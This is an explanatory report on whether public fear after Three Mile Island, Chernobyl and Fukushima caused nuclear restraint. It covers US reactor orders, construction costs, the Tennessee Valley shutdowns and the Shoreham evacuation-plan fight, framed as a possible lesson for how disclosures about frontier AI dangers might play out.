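# Nuclear power after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima: when public fear restrained a technology, and what that implies for AI

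## The three accidents and the question of what fear caused

Nuclear power stations make electricity from the heat that uranium atoms release when they split. Congress opened the industry to private American companies in 1954. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004) dates a surge in reactor orders to the mid-1960s, when electricity companies came to see nuclear plants as able to compete with coal. Three accidents have since shaped public opinion of nuclear power: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. Afterwards, some countries stopped building reactors, some shut the ones they had, and others kept building.

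Public fear is a common explanation for why some countries gave up nuclear power. If it is correct, they gave up a useful technology they knew how to build because it frightened people, and anyone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous will want to know whether the same could happen again. But reactors are also very expensive, demand for electricity rises and falls, and political parties have their own reasons for taking sides. Anyone attributing a halt to fear has to account for these other causes first.

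### What happened at the three plants

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators failed at Three Mile Island's second reactor. The reactor shut itself down. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, but the control room instruments indicated that it had closed, so cooling water escaped as steam without the operators knowing. They had no gauge for the water level around the core and, believing it was covered, cut back the emergency cooling water. Physics Today reported an official estimate that as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core was uncovered three hours into the accident. Part of the core melted, but very little radiation got out. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, the roughly 2 million people in the area received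 on average about 1 millirem above the natural background. A chest X-ray gives about 6. Two days after the accident began, the state's governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and many other people left without being ordered to. Over the following weekend, some NRC officials wrongly believed that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor vessel was about to explode.

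President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under the mathematician John Kemeny. One projection in the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* put the expected number of extra cancer deaths at 0.7, which means about a 50 percent chance of no extra deaths, 35 percent of one and 12 percent of two. The commissioners thought it practically certain, on every estimate they considered, that the number would stay below ten. About 325,000 people living within 50 miles would die of cancer anyway, so no statistical method could ever detect the extra cases. The worst health effect the commissioners found was severe but short-lived mental stress. The financial damage would be $1 billion to $2 billion even if the reactor ran again, which it never did.

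Chernobyl was far worse. On 26 April 1986 operators were running a low-power test on the plant's fourth reactor, which had design flaws, with its safety systems switched off. The power surged out of control and steam explosions destroyed the reactor, which went on releasing radioactive material for about ten days. The accident contaminated more than 200,000 square kilometres of Europe, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. Soviet authorities moved 116,000 people straight away and the total eventually reached about 350,000, but the later moves did little to reduce exposure, as the press release for the WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005) noted. The early deaths are not in dispute. Acute radiation syndrome, the illness that follows a very high dose, struck 134 plant staff and emergency workers and killed 28 of them within four months, according to *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation*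 (2011) from UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation. Two other workers died at once from other injuries. Children also drank milk that contained radioactive iodine, because the authorities were slow to stop them. By 2005 doctors had found more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people who had been under 18 at the time of the accident. A substantial fraction of these cancers were due to the radiation, and 15 of the patients had died.

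The dispute is over how many other people Chernobyl's radiation will kill. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of eight UN bodies and the three most affected governments, concluded in 2005 that up to 4,000 people might eventually die of it. That figure, published by the WHO, covers about 600,000 people, made up of the emergency workers of 1986 and 1987, the first evacuees and the residents of the most contaminated districts. By then, fewer than 50 deaths had been directly attributed to the radiation. A year later, UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl* reported a higher WHO figure of up to 9,000 excess cancer deaths. For Europe as a whole, IARC (2018), the WHO's cancer agency, expects a large number of cancers, but such a small share of all cancers that they will probably never show up in national statistics.

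UNSCEAR declined to give any total, for a reason that applies to every such figure. Most of the projected deaths come from multiplying a tiny individual risk by a very large population, usually on the assumption that risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero. Regulators use that assumption because it is cautious, but studies of adults have not confirmed it at doses well below 0.1 sievert, and the committee thought that projections built on it could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The total therefore depends heavily on how many lightly exposed people the analyst includes, and respectable sources give both small and large totals.

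On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and the tsunami that followed cut the electricity supply at Fukushima Daiichi and disabled safety systems. Without cooling, the cores of three of the plant's six reactors suffered severe damage and released very large amounts of radioactive material over a prolonged period. The earthquake and tsunami killed more than 20,000 people. Ten years later, the UN Information Service (2021) reported UNSCEAR's finding that there was no documented harm to the health of Fukushima residents directly attributable to radiation, and that any future cancers caused by radiation were unlikely to be discernible. Screeners did find many more thyroid cancers in children than expected, but UNSCEAR attributed them to very sensitive ultrasound equipment, which picks up abnormalities that would otherwise have gone undetected.

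That finding covers only radiation. As Japan's Ministry of the Environment points out, UNSCEAR left out distress, stigma and the loss of homes and livelihoods. Well over 100,000 people left the area around the plant, and the evacuation itself led to deaths, mostly among the old and the sick. Similarly, the Forum called the effect on mental health the largest public health problem created by the Chernobyl accident. Some of the harm in both places came from the fear of radiation and from the measures people took against it. Those measures may still have been right, given what officials knew at the time.

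### Dread risk, and accidents as signals

Three Mile Island drew much more attention than its death toll alone would explain. The standard explanation comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987). Slovic and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as whether those exposed had a choice, whether the effects were delayed and whether many could die at once. They then looked at which qualities went together. They named one cluster dread risk, which describes hazards that people judge uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic, and fear more than the expected deaths would suggest. A separate cluster described hazards that are new, invisible and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored near the top on both. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked it the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, while a panel of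 experts ranked it twentieth.

Slovic also argued that an accident provides information as well as causing harm. A train crash that kills many people may disturb society very little, because people already know that trains sometimes crash and roughly how often. But a small accident in an unfamiliar system can lead people to conclude that the experts do not have it under control and that something worse is coming. His main example was Three Mile Island, which caused few if any deaths but imposed enormous costs on the industry. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which Slovic co-wrote, developed the idea into a general framework in which psychological, social and cultural processes can make the response to a hazard larger or smaller than a technical assessment would predict.

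Reacting to more than the death toll is sensible if an accident reveals that a catastrophe is more likely than experts had claimed, so none of this implies that the public was in error. The Kemeny Commission took this possibility seriously and asked what would have happened if one more thing had gone wrong. Its calculations indicated that even after a complete meltdown, the containment building and the rock beneath it would very probably have held in most of the radioactivity. The commissioners added that they could not be certain, that they had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and that the people in charge had been experimenting for part of the first day. They judged that "the accident had already gone too far to make it tolerable", whatever the death toll.

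Most Americans did not fear nuclear power at first. Walker cites a February 1956 poll in which 69 percent said they had "no fear" of a nuclear plant in their own community, and a 1960 telephone survey in which only 6 percent opposed using atomic power for electricity. By the 1970s Americans were arguing bitterly about nuclear power. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-disaster at a Californian reactor, opened in more than 600 American cinemas twelve days before the accident at Three Mile Island. Because the public had already been arguing about reactors for years, it is harder to say how much of what followed was due to the accident.

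### Why a reactor is easy to stop early and costly to give up late

Fear also affects a planned reactor differently from a finished one, because most of a reactor's cost comes before it sells any electricity. A coal or gas plant is fairly cheap to build but keeps burning expensive fuel. Walker describes the reactor's much higher capital requirement as a major disadvantage against fossil fuel. In the 1960s the two leading American manufacturers, General Electric and Westinghouse, hid that disadvantage for a while by selling complete plants at a fixed price. They lost hundreds of millions of dollars and stopped. After that, buyers bore most of the risk of cost overruns.

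A hypothetical example shows how delay raises the cost of nuclear power. A utility builds a reactor for $5 billion, borrowing $1 billion at the start of each of five years at 10 percent interest, and repays nothing until the plant runs. By the end of the fifth year it owes about $6.7 billion. If a dispute over the operating licence then keeps the finished plant idle for three years, interest alone raises the debt to about $8.9 billion. If the plant still produces as much electricity over its life as it would have without the delay, the part of the price of its electricity that goes to the lenders has to be a third higher.

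Before the first loan, the same utility could have cancelled the project and lost only what it had spent on plans and permits, perhaps $100 million. Once the plant is finished, it can be worth running even if no one would order one like it today. Suppose it earns $1.2 billion a year from electricity and costs $300 million a year to fuel and run. Closing it would give up $900 million a year and leave the whole debt to be repaid. Even if the price of electricity fell by half, so that the plant earned less than the interest on its debt, the owner would lose less by running it than by closing it.

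We would therefore expect public fear to prevent more reactors than it closes. Closing a working plant would take legal force or money for compensation. The example also shows why fear and cost are so hard to separate. When a protest delays a licence, the utility pays more interest, and the delay appears in its accounts as a cost. Regulation can have the same effect. The NRC says that after Three Mile Island it tightened its oversight and required changes in equipment, training and emergency planning. Such changes can make reactors both safer and more expensive, and a utility that then cancels a plant will truthfully give cost as the reason.

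### The test

Restraint here means not building, or no longer using, a technology that one could build and would otherwise have reason to use. One form is a moratorium, a halt to new permits or to operation that the government intends to be temporary or to last until some condition is met. A phase-out, which goes further, is a decision to close existing reactors by set dates, or at the end of their licensed lives, and not to replace them.

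An accident caused a halt only to the extent that the halt would not have happened without it. If a country planned ten reactors and built three after an accident, but weak demand would have cut the programme to five anyway, fear accounts for two of the seven unbuilt reactors. If an accident only brings a closure forward, fear accounts for the years between the actual closure and the date the plant would otherwise have closed. The comparison uses the costs and demand that would have existed without the accident, so when frightened voters or regulators delay a project, the added expense counts as an effect of fear.

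Nobody can observe what a country would have done if the accident had not happened, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of the trend before the accident, the record of countries that faced similar costs and reacted differently, and the dates on which governments and companies made their decisions. The dates alone rule out some simple explanations. American utilities were already ordering fewer reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and Germany, which closed its last plant in 2023, had a phase-out law years before Fukushima.

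An accident may shift public opinion, decisions (votes, laws, permits and contracts), or the number of reactors a country builds or closes. Pollsters measure shifts in opinion within days, and these can fade within a few years. Only a change in the number of reactors built or closed is restraint in the full sense, and it is much the slowest to appear. Polls can swing sharply while every plant keeps running, and a later parliament can repeal a phase-out before the first closure date.

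"Frontier AI" here means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the companies that train them. A "disclosure" is a public revelation by a developer, an insider or an outside investigator that such a system is dangerous, whether or not it has harmed anyone. Like the Three Mile Island accident, a disclosure may involve little or no harm and matter mainly as a signal of something worse. The question is which conditions led fear of reactors to produce lasting restraint, and how many of them a disclosure would share.

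## United States: reactor orders before and after Three Mile Island

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. This makes the common belief that the accident ended reactor building in the United States hard to accept as it stands. *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research group that favours nuclear power, gives a version of this belief based on cost. It says that the costs of plants then under construction "went through the roof" after the accident, and that the country stopped building as a result.

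### Orders collapsed before the accident

An order is a utility's contract for a reactor, and a cancellation is the abandonment of a reactor already on order. A year after the accident, Time counted 41 orders in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979. The official table, in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, has 42 for 1973 and agrees on the other two years. Two economists at Caltech, Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, had only 37 for 1973, so compilers evidently disagreed about which contracts to count. They did not disagree about the collapse. The official figures for the years around the accident are:

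| Year | Orders | Cancellations | Construction permits | Full-power operating licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 15 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 | 15 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 4 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 4 |
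| 1983 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 1984 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

US reactor orders fell by nine-tenths between 1973 and 1975. Utilities ordered only 13 reactors from 1975 through 1978, and by 1984 they had cancelled or indefinitely deferred all 13, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Davis (2019), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, an article for the American Nuclear Society, points out that no reactor ordered after 1973 was finished. He concludes that the events of 1974, rather than the accident at Three Mile Island, ended the American nuclear build-out.

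Jonathan Koomey of Stanford and Nathan Hultman of the University of Maryland made the best-known case against blaming the accident in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) and again in a journal article two years later. They found that about 40 percent of all the reactors American utilities ever cancelled were cancelled before 1979. The official table gives nearly the same share, 53 of 124 by the end of 1978. Montgomery and Quirk were already describing a "rags-to-riches-to-rags story" in January 1978, although they thought orders might recover, as orders for heavy equipment often do after a slump.

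Koomey and Hultman put slower growth in demand first among their causes. Utilities in the early 1970s mostly forecast demand by extending the past trend of about 7 percent a year, a rate that doubles demand in ten years. From 1973 to 1982 demand grew by only 2.6 percent a year, or 29 percent over ten years. A utility that had planned to double its capacity therefore needed less than a third of the new plants it had planned. Many of those plants were already under way, so utilities ended up with far more capacity than they could use. They normally aim for capacity 15 to 20 percent above peak demand, but Koomey and Hultman calculate that the national margin reached 35 percent in 1975 and stayed between 30 and 41 percent until 1984.

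At the same time, utilities found it harder to raise money. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated the industry, reported that by the end of September 1974 utilities had deferred 70 reactors already on order and cancelled nine. It attributed this to an unexpected drop in demand and the difficulty of raising capital during inflation. In 1970 almost 80 percent of utilities had one of the two highest bond ratings. By the early 1980s fewer than a quarter did, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, and in 1981 the average utility's shares sold for 70 percent of the book value of its assets. Interest rates peaked at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981, which would have hurt anyone trying to finish a reactor even without the accident at Three Mile Island.

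Slow demand and high interest rates affected coal plants too, but utilities cancelled over 100 reactors between 1972 and 1983, more than twice the number of coal plants they cancelled. The Office of Technology Assessment thought cost was the biggest reason for the difference. After allowing for inflation, reactors due in the 1980s cost more than five times as much as those completed in 1971, while the cost of coal plants had roughly tripled. Coal plants also took 40 to 50 percent less time to build, which mattered to utilities that no longer trusted their own forecasts.

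Public opposition contributed to these earlier troubles. Montgomery and Quirk attributed most of the cost increase after 1970 to licensing changes brought about by intervenors, the citizens and groups who contested permits at hearings and in court. In 1971 intervenors won a ruling over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that forced the Atomic Energy Commission to review the environmental effects of each reactor. So some of the costs that stopped orders before 1979 originated in distrust of reactors, though they cannot be counted as an effect of the accident.

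### What changed in 1979

Construction permits seem to provide much stronger evidence than orders that the accident stopped new plants. The regulator issued 15 permits in 1977, 13 in 1978, two in 1979, and then none until 2012. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024), a working paper by two Northwestern University researchers, calls this a de facto moratorium on new plants. The drop in permits appears to have come later than the drop in orders because a permit is issued some years after an order. Most permits of the late 1970s were for reactors that utilities had ordered before orders collapsed. Without new orders, permits would have dwindled in the 1980s anyway, though probably not to zero within a year.

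The pause in operating licences was short. The NRC granted none in 1979, not even low-power licences for testing, but it granted two full-power licences in 1980 and 51 in total between 1980 and 1996. A good part of the American nuclear fleet therefore started up after the accident. The fleet grew from 70 reactors at the end of 1978 to a peak of 112 in 1990.

The accident mainly hurt plants that were already under construction. Poberejsky and Gex count 94 such reactors in March 1979, of which utilities completed 52 and cancelled 42. Cancellations averaged about nine a year from 1974 to 1978 and ten a year from 1979 to 1984, but far more of the later ones involved reactors that utilities had started to build. By Poberejsky and Gex's count, utilities had dropped only three reactors during construction before the accident, and the other cancelled reactors existed only on paper. Between 1980 and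 1984, utilities abandoned 32 during construction. This is a fair objection to the 40 percent figure, which counts cancelled plans and partly built reactors equally.

New safety requirements account for part of this. The NRC could order design changes in a plant already under construction, and after the accident it used that power widely. Builders sometimes had to tear out and redo finished work. Time reported that the average building time had risen from about seven years in 1970 to twelve in 1980. Koomey and Hultman's data are consistent with the accident having lengthened construction. The shortest construction time was about five years for reactors begun between 1966 and 1972. It rose sharply for those begun in 1973, peaked for those begun in 1974 and fell for later ones. Reactors begun in 1973 and 1974 would have been far enough along in 1979 to be expensive to alter, while later ones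 could still be redesigned on paper. Koomey and Hultman call this only suggestive.

However, some of the delay was deliberate. A utility with too much capacity and expensive debt has good reason to build slowly. By January 1980, Victor Gilinsky, a member of the NRC, was arguing that slower demand growth made long projects such as reactors hard to justify. The worst failures of the period also had several causes. The Washington Public Power Supply System tried to build five reactors on three sites to three different designs, in a region with plenty of hydroelectric power and a surplus of electricity. By 1983 its cost estimate had risen from $4.1 billion to $23.8 billion, and the project ended in one of the largest municipal bond defaults in American history. Stricter rules after 1979 probably made things worse, but the project would have been in trouble without them.

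### Opinion, a film and the official story

The thriller *The China Syndrome* was in cinemas when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Its title refers to the joke that a molten core would burn through the earth to China, and one character warns that such an accident could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. The film gave audiences a vivid picture of what the news from Harrisburg might mean, but its effect on public opinion is hard to determine. It came out within two weeks of the accident, so polls taken before and after cannot separate the effects of the two. Reactor orders had already disappeared years before either.

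Officials made things worse by contradicting themselves and one another. On the first day, Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor told reporters that everything was under control, then said a few hours later that the situation was more complex than the company had led the state to believe. Over the weekend, NRC staff and others on the site disagreed about whether the hydrogen bubble could explode. Walter Cronkite, the country's most trusted newsreader, told viewers that "it could get much worse". People who heard this had some reason to conclude that nobody was in charge. Koomey and Hultman list the industry's loss of credibility as a cause of decline separate from the new rules. They also link that loss to other episodes, including a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

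Polls shifted less abruptly than news coverage. A Harris poll reported in Time a year after the accident found that a majority of Americans still favoured nuclear power, but a similar majority opposed a plant in their own community. In the 1950s, most people had said they would not fear living near one. According to Time, the active anti-nuclear movement was only slightly stronger than before the accident, but far more people were uneasy. In *Nuclear Power: Three Decades of Public Opinion*, Rosa and Dunlap (1994) describe a longer decline in support, with opponents of new plants in the majority during the 1980s. Opinion turned against new plants when nobody was trying to order one, so it may have helped keep orders at zero but cannot have caused the initial fall.

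Investors also learned from the accident that a reactor operating legally could become a total loss in a morning. Eric Van Loon of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, told Time in 1983 that "a $2 billion investment could disintegrate in 30 seconds". The Office of Technology Assessment noted that insurance covered only a fraction of what a disabling accident might cost. The accident could therefore lead a utility board to decide against a reactor on financial grounds, even if the board had no fear of radiation.

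### The dispute over construction costs

If the accident raised the cost of reactors enough, it could have kept them out of the market long after demand recovered. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, who collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, argued in 2016 that the accident had a distinctive effect on costs. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary of the paper, calls the United States an outlier and concludes that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, relies on the paper's central comparison, which found that American reactors under construction in March 1979 and later finished cost 2.8 times as much at the median as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build.

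That comparison uses overnight costs, which exclude interest, as if each plant had been built in a single night. In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object that there is no economic basis for comparing reactors this way. For example, the hypothetical plant in the previous section cost $5 billion overnight and about $6.7 billion with five years of borrowing at 10 percent. If the same $5 billion were spread over eleven years, the total would be about $9.3 billion, but the overnight cost would not change.

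This objection strengthens the case that the accident hurt the plants then under construction. Koomey and colleagues agree that the accident raised costs, through new requirements and through longer and therefore more expensive financing, but they reject the larger conclusion. They say that in the modern era overnight costs fell in only one of the seven countries, South Korea, and that the figures there came from the national nuclear utility without an independent audit. They also complained that the data behind the paper were not public, though the Breakthrough Institute now offers them for download.

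The 2.8 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares later reactors with earlier ones and costs were already rising steeply before the accident. In one of the official series that Montgomery and Quirk reproduce, the average new reactor cost $217 per kilowatt in 1972 and $560 in 1976. Those figures include inflation, but general prices rose much more slowly. The number of official guides on acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Even without the accident, reactors finished in the mid-1980s would have cost more than those finished in the mid-1970s, and the 2.8 figure includes that increase. Costs also varied widely among the plants that were under construction when the accident happened. Florida's St. Lucie 2 took six years and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, while some others cost nearly $11,000. The same regulator oversaw all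 of them, so management, financing and the local need for electricity must explain much of the difference.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) divided the cost of one standard Westinghouse design into 61 accounts and followed each from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs caused 72 percent of the increase. These include engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, but not the materials, labour and equipment that go into the plant itself. Pielke links this result closely to the regulator's demands for changes during construction, but the researchers say that the increase cannot easily be attributed to any one source. They cite a 1988 government account that attributes it to the growing number of rules, but also to constant redesign, rework, engineering done too soon before construction, and low morale on site.

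The study went further for one component, the containment building, by using design drawings. The building's cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, "due only in part to safety regulations", with falling labour productivity another major factor. The study's first period also begins three years before the accident. People who quote the 72 percent as the share of the cost increase caused by safety rules, or by the accident, are therefore claiming too much.

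### Reactors under construction and reactors never ordered

The accident made many of the reactors under construction in 1979 slower and more expensive to finish, which Koomey and Hultman do not dispute. It was probably also the deciding factor for some of the 42 that were abandoned, though nobody has shown how many. Utilities also faced interest rates that peaked at around 20 percent within about two years of the accident, and they had been carrying a large surplus of capacity since the mid-1970s. Koomey and Hultman suggest comparing building times with the growth in demand state by state. That would help separate the effect of the new federal rules from that of the surplus, because the rules applied in every state but only some states had surplus capacity.

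Poberejsky and Gex make a much larger claim about orders never placed, estimating that the United States would have about 200 more reactors today without the accident. They use a method called synthetic control, which compares the United States with a weighted average of other countries, chosen to match its history up to 1979. The method treats the gap that opens afterwards as the effect of the accident.

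That estimate is hard to believe. Utilities cancelled only 71 reactors from 1979 onward. Even if the accident had caused every one of those cancellations, about 130 of the missing 200 would have to be reactors that nobody had ordered, at a time when utilities had been ordering two to four a year. Because reactors take years to build, the collapse in orders in 1974 and 1975 would have reduced the number of working reactors mainly in the 1980s, after the accident. A synthetic control would then attribute the effects of the oil crisis to the accident. Even according to the working paper, demand was growing too slowly to support the plans utilities had announced.

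Poberejsky and Gex are more persuasive about the longer run. In 1982 utilities were still planning large power stations, with about 43 gigawatts of new coal plants and only 11 of nuclear due for completion between 1988 and 1991. They argue that if the nuclear industry had slowed down but kept building a few reactors, it would have kept its skilled workers and suppliers, and new plants would be much less expensive now. The 40 percent figure doesn't count against this argument, because it concerns why orders collapsed, not why they never recovered. But Poberejsky and Gex assume that some utilities would have kept ordering reactors, when almost none were doing so by 1978.

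On this evidence, the accident did not cause the collapse, but it ended some reactor projects that might have survived and may have prevented a recovery. Fear therefore stopped some of the 42 abandoned reactors and an unknown number of later orders, which would also have depended on demand and prices returning to roughly 1960s levels.

### Coal in the Tennessee Valley

Fear and stricter oversight also kept some finished reactors idle, and it is easier to see what replaced their output. In 1985 the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority shut all five of its working reactors, at Browns Ferry and Sequoyah, over safety problems. Two restarted in 1988, one in 1991 and one in 1995, but the fifth was still shut in 2003.

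In *Impacts of nuclear plant shutdown on coal-fired power generation and infant health* (2017), the economist Edson Severnini found that the Authority's coal plants replaced the electricity lost in the shutdowns almost unit for unit. Particle pollution rose in the counties with those plants, and in the most affected places babies were born lighter, which is a warning sign for later health. He attributes the shutdowns to the tougher inspections that followed Three Mile Island.

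The inspectors may still have been right. Browns Ferry had a serious fire in 1975, and Severnini's study measures the harm done by the coal but not the accidents that the shutdown might have prevented. The harm he found depended on what replaced the reactors' electricity. In the Tennessee Valley of the 1980s that was coal, and it harmed people who had no say in the decision. The same shutdown would have done much less damage if gas, wind or lower consumption had made up for the lost power.

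### Does the halt still hold?

The halt legally ended in February 2012, when the NRC licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. This was less than a year after Fukushima, at one of the worst moments for public confidence since 1986. The reactors cost about $35 billion, up from an original estimate of $14 billion. Pielke reports that the Department of Energy attributed the overruns to faulty components, late deliveries, incomplete engineering and a workforce that had not built a reactor for thirty years. That inexperience is the best evidence that the long halt itself made it harder to start building again. The owners of a similar pair of reactors in South Carolina abandoned the project in 2017 after spending $9 billion, though no accident or wave of protest had occurred in the meantime.

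Since then, politics and demand have become more favourable to the industry. A 2024 law capped some of the fees that the NRC charges applicants, although, as Pielke notes, the agency must still recover most of its costs from the companies it regulates. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also told it to reconsider the assumption that even tiny doses of radiation carry some risk. Most projections of Chernobyl's death toll rely on that assumption.

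AI data centres have given utilities large customers who expect to need much more electricity, which utilities had not had since the early 1970s. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy twenty years of output from the undamaged first reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Google signed a similar contract in 2025 for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The owner of a third closed plant, Palisades in Michigan, is also bringing it back. Public support has recovered too, with Gallup finding 44 percent of Americans in favour of nuclear energy in 2016 and 61 percent in 2025.

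Restarting a closed reactor avoids most of the cost that stopped utilities from ordering new ones, so these contracts are weak evidence of whether anyone will build at Vogtle's price. But Vogtle's second new reactor cost less than its first, which suggests that American builders can still learn. The Department of Energy thinks that bringing back suppliers and lowering costs would take firm orders for at least five to ten reactors of a single design. American utilities last ordered that many reactors in 1974.

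## Shoreham and California: how states and counties gained a veto

An American utility needs the consent of more than one government to build and run a reactor. Only the federal government may decide whether a reactor is safe, but the states decide whether a new power station is needed and what a utility may charge for its electricity. In the 1970s and 1980s, several states and one county on Long Island found ways to obstruct reactors that federal law allowed. Some of them became veto points, a term for any person, body or vote whose refusal is enough to stop a project.

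### The evacuation-plan rule

Before 1979, state and local governments planned for reactor accidents voluntarily, if at all, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff paper. Regulators assumed that good engineering made such plans unnecessary. The confusion around Three Mile Island led them to abandon that assumption, and in August 1980 the NRC announced that it would not license any new reactor without "reasonable assurance" that officials could and would protect the people nearby in an emergency. The plans had to cover direct radiation within about ten miles and contaminated food within about fifty. If a working reactor's plan was deficient, the owner had four months to correct it before the NRC decided whether to shut the plant.

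A utility cannot close roads or give orders to the police, so it needed the cooperation of state and local governments. Members of Congress warned that this would let those governments block a reactor by doing nothing. But as Walker recounts, in July 1979 the Senate had narrowly rejected three proposals to let the NRC supply emergency plans for unwilling states.

The commissioners also saw that a state or county could block a reactor by refusing to take part in emergency planning. In the text of the rule, which the NRC lawyer Cutchin (1980) sent to a licensing board, they compared this power with ones that states already had, such as zoning and control of electricity rates. But they noted that zoning generally involves a single decision about a site, while emergency planning requires local governments to keep renewing their commitment. A county could therefore accept a proposed reactor and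 then refuse to cooperate after the owner had spent billions. The commissioners expected local officials to act as "partners".

### Suffolk County withdraws

In April 1965, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced a reactor at Shoreham, on the island's north shore, which it expected to cost $65 million to $75 million. The estimate rose to $217 million in 1969, after LILCO chose a larger reactor, and to $560 million in 1973, when construction began. By the late 1970s, before the new rule existed, it was approaching $2 billion.

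In February 1983, with the plant nearly built, Suffolk County's legislature voted 15 to 1 that the county could not be safely evacuated. The only way off the island by land runs through New York City, at least 60 miles from the plant. The new governor, Mario Cuomo, ordered state officials not to approve any plan that LILCO sponsored. The federal rule required preparations only for the area within about ten miles of the plant. But during the Three Mile Island accident many people had left without being told to, and on Long Island such people would have used the same few roads as those told to leave.

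LILCO carried on, and in 1985 the NRC allowed it to test the reactor at up to 5 percent of full power. Even a short test makes parts of a plant radioactive and therefore more expensive to dismantle, but LILCO's managers expected a full licence and thought waiting would cost more. In September Hurricane Gloria cut power across the island, for nearly two weeks in some places, and customers blamed the company. In December the state's Public Service Commission, which sets electricity rates, ruled that management errors had caused $1.4 billion of Shoreham's cost and that stockholders would have to bear it.

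The Chernobyl accident followed in April 1986. Within three months the state legislature had created the Long Island Power Authority, which could close Shoreham and could take over LILCO if doing so would not raise rates. *Newsday*, the local newspaper, found that 43 percent of Long Islanders opposed the plant in 1981 and 74 percent in 1986. The New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996) reports a widespread belief that Chernobyl heightened residents' fears, but it also cites the plant's cost, the failure of its backup generators in a 1983 test and anger over the hurricane.

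The county had refused to cooperate three years before Chernobyl, so the accident did not start the fight, but it probably made it easier to persuade politicians to close a finished plant. Walker cites a national poll from May 1986 in which 78 percent opposed building more reactors, but 54 percent still opposed shutting those already running. Shoreham had never supplied a customer, so nobody would lose electricity they were used to getting.

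### Washington tries to get round the refusal

A June 1980 law allowed the NRC to accept a utility's own emergency plan if the state or local plan was missing or inadequate. In 1986 the commissioners decided that they had to consider LILCO's plan, and in late 1987 they adopted a rule for judging such plans. The rule relied on what they called the "realism doctrine" (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1988). They presumed that state and local officials would respond in a real emergency, whatever they had said beforehand, and would generally follow the utility's plan.

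The change affected only two pending licences, for Shoreham and for Seabrook in New Hampshire, but it drew about 11,500 individual letters and 27,000 form letters. The House of Representatives voted 261 to 160 against exempting the two plants from the change. The commissioners conceded that a local refusal could still block a reactor if the utility could not show its own plan was adequate.

President Reagan went further in November 1988 with an executive order (Reagan Library, 1988) that directed the Federal Emergency Management Agency to help utilities plan for emergencies wherever states or counties would not, and to take command in an emergency if no competent local authority was available. When a reporter asked what would happen if local officials disagreed with the agency during an accident, an administration official replied, "I'm not sure what the outcome of that would be" (Los Angeles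 Times, *Reagan Acts to Curb States’ Ability to Block A-Plants*).

By then New York was trying to close the plant before the NRC could license it. Cuomo and LILCO reached a first deal in May 1988, described in the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. The state would buy Shoreham for $1 and dismantle it, and LILCO would get rate increases of 5 percent a year for three years. LILCO also promised not to run the reactor above its test level even if the NRC licensed it. Time reported that the state had prepared a $7.8 billion bid for the whole company in case the talks failed.

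The legislature did not ratify that deal, so Cuomo and LILCO signed another in February 1989 that did not need its approval. The state's highest court upheld the second deal in 1991 in *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. Cuomo*. One judge, Hancock, objected that the law allowed the new authority to acquire Shoreham only if it also replaced LILCO and could supply cheaper power.

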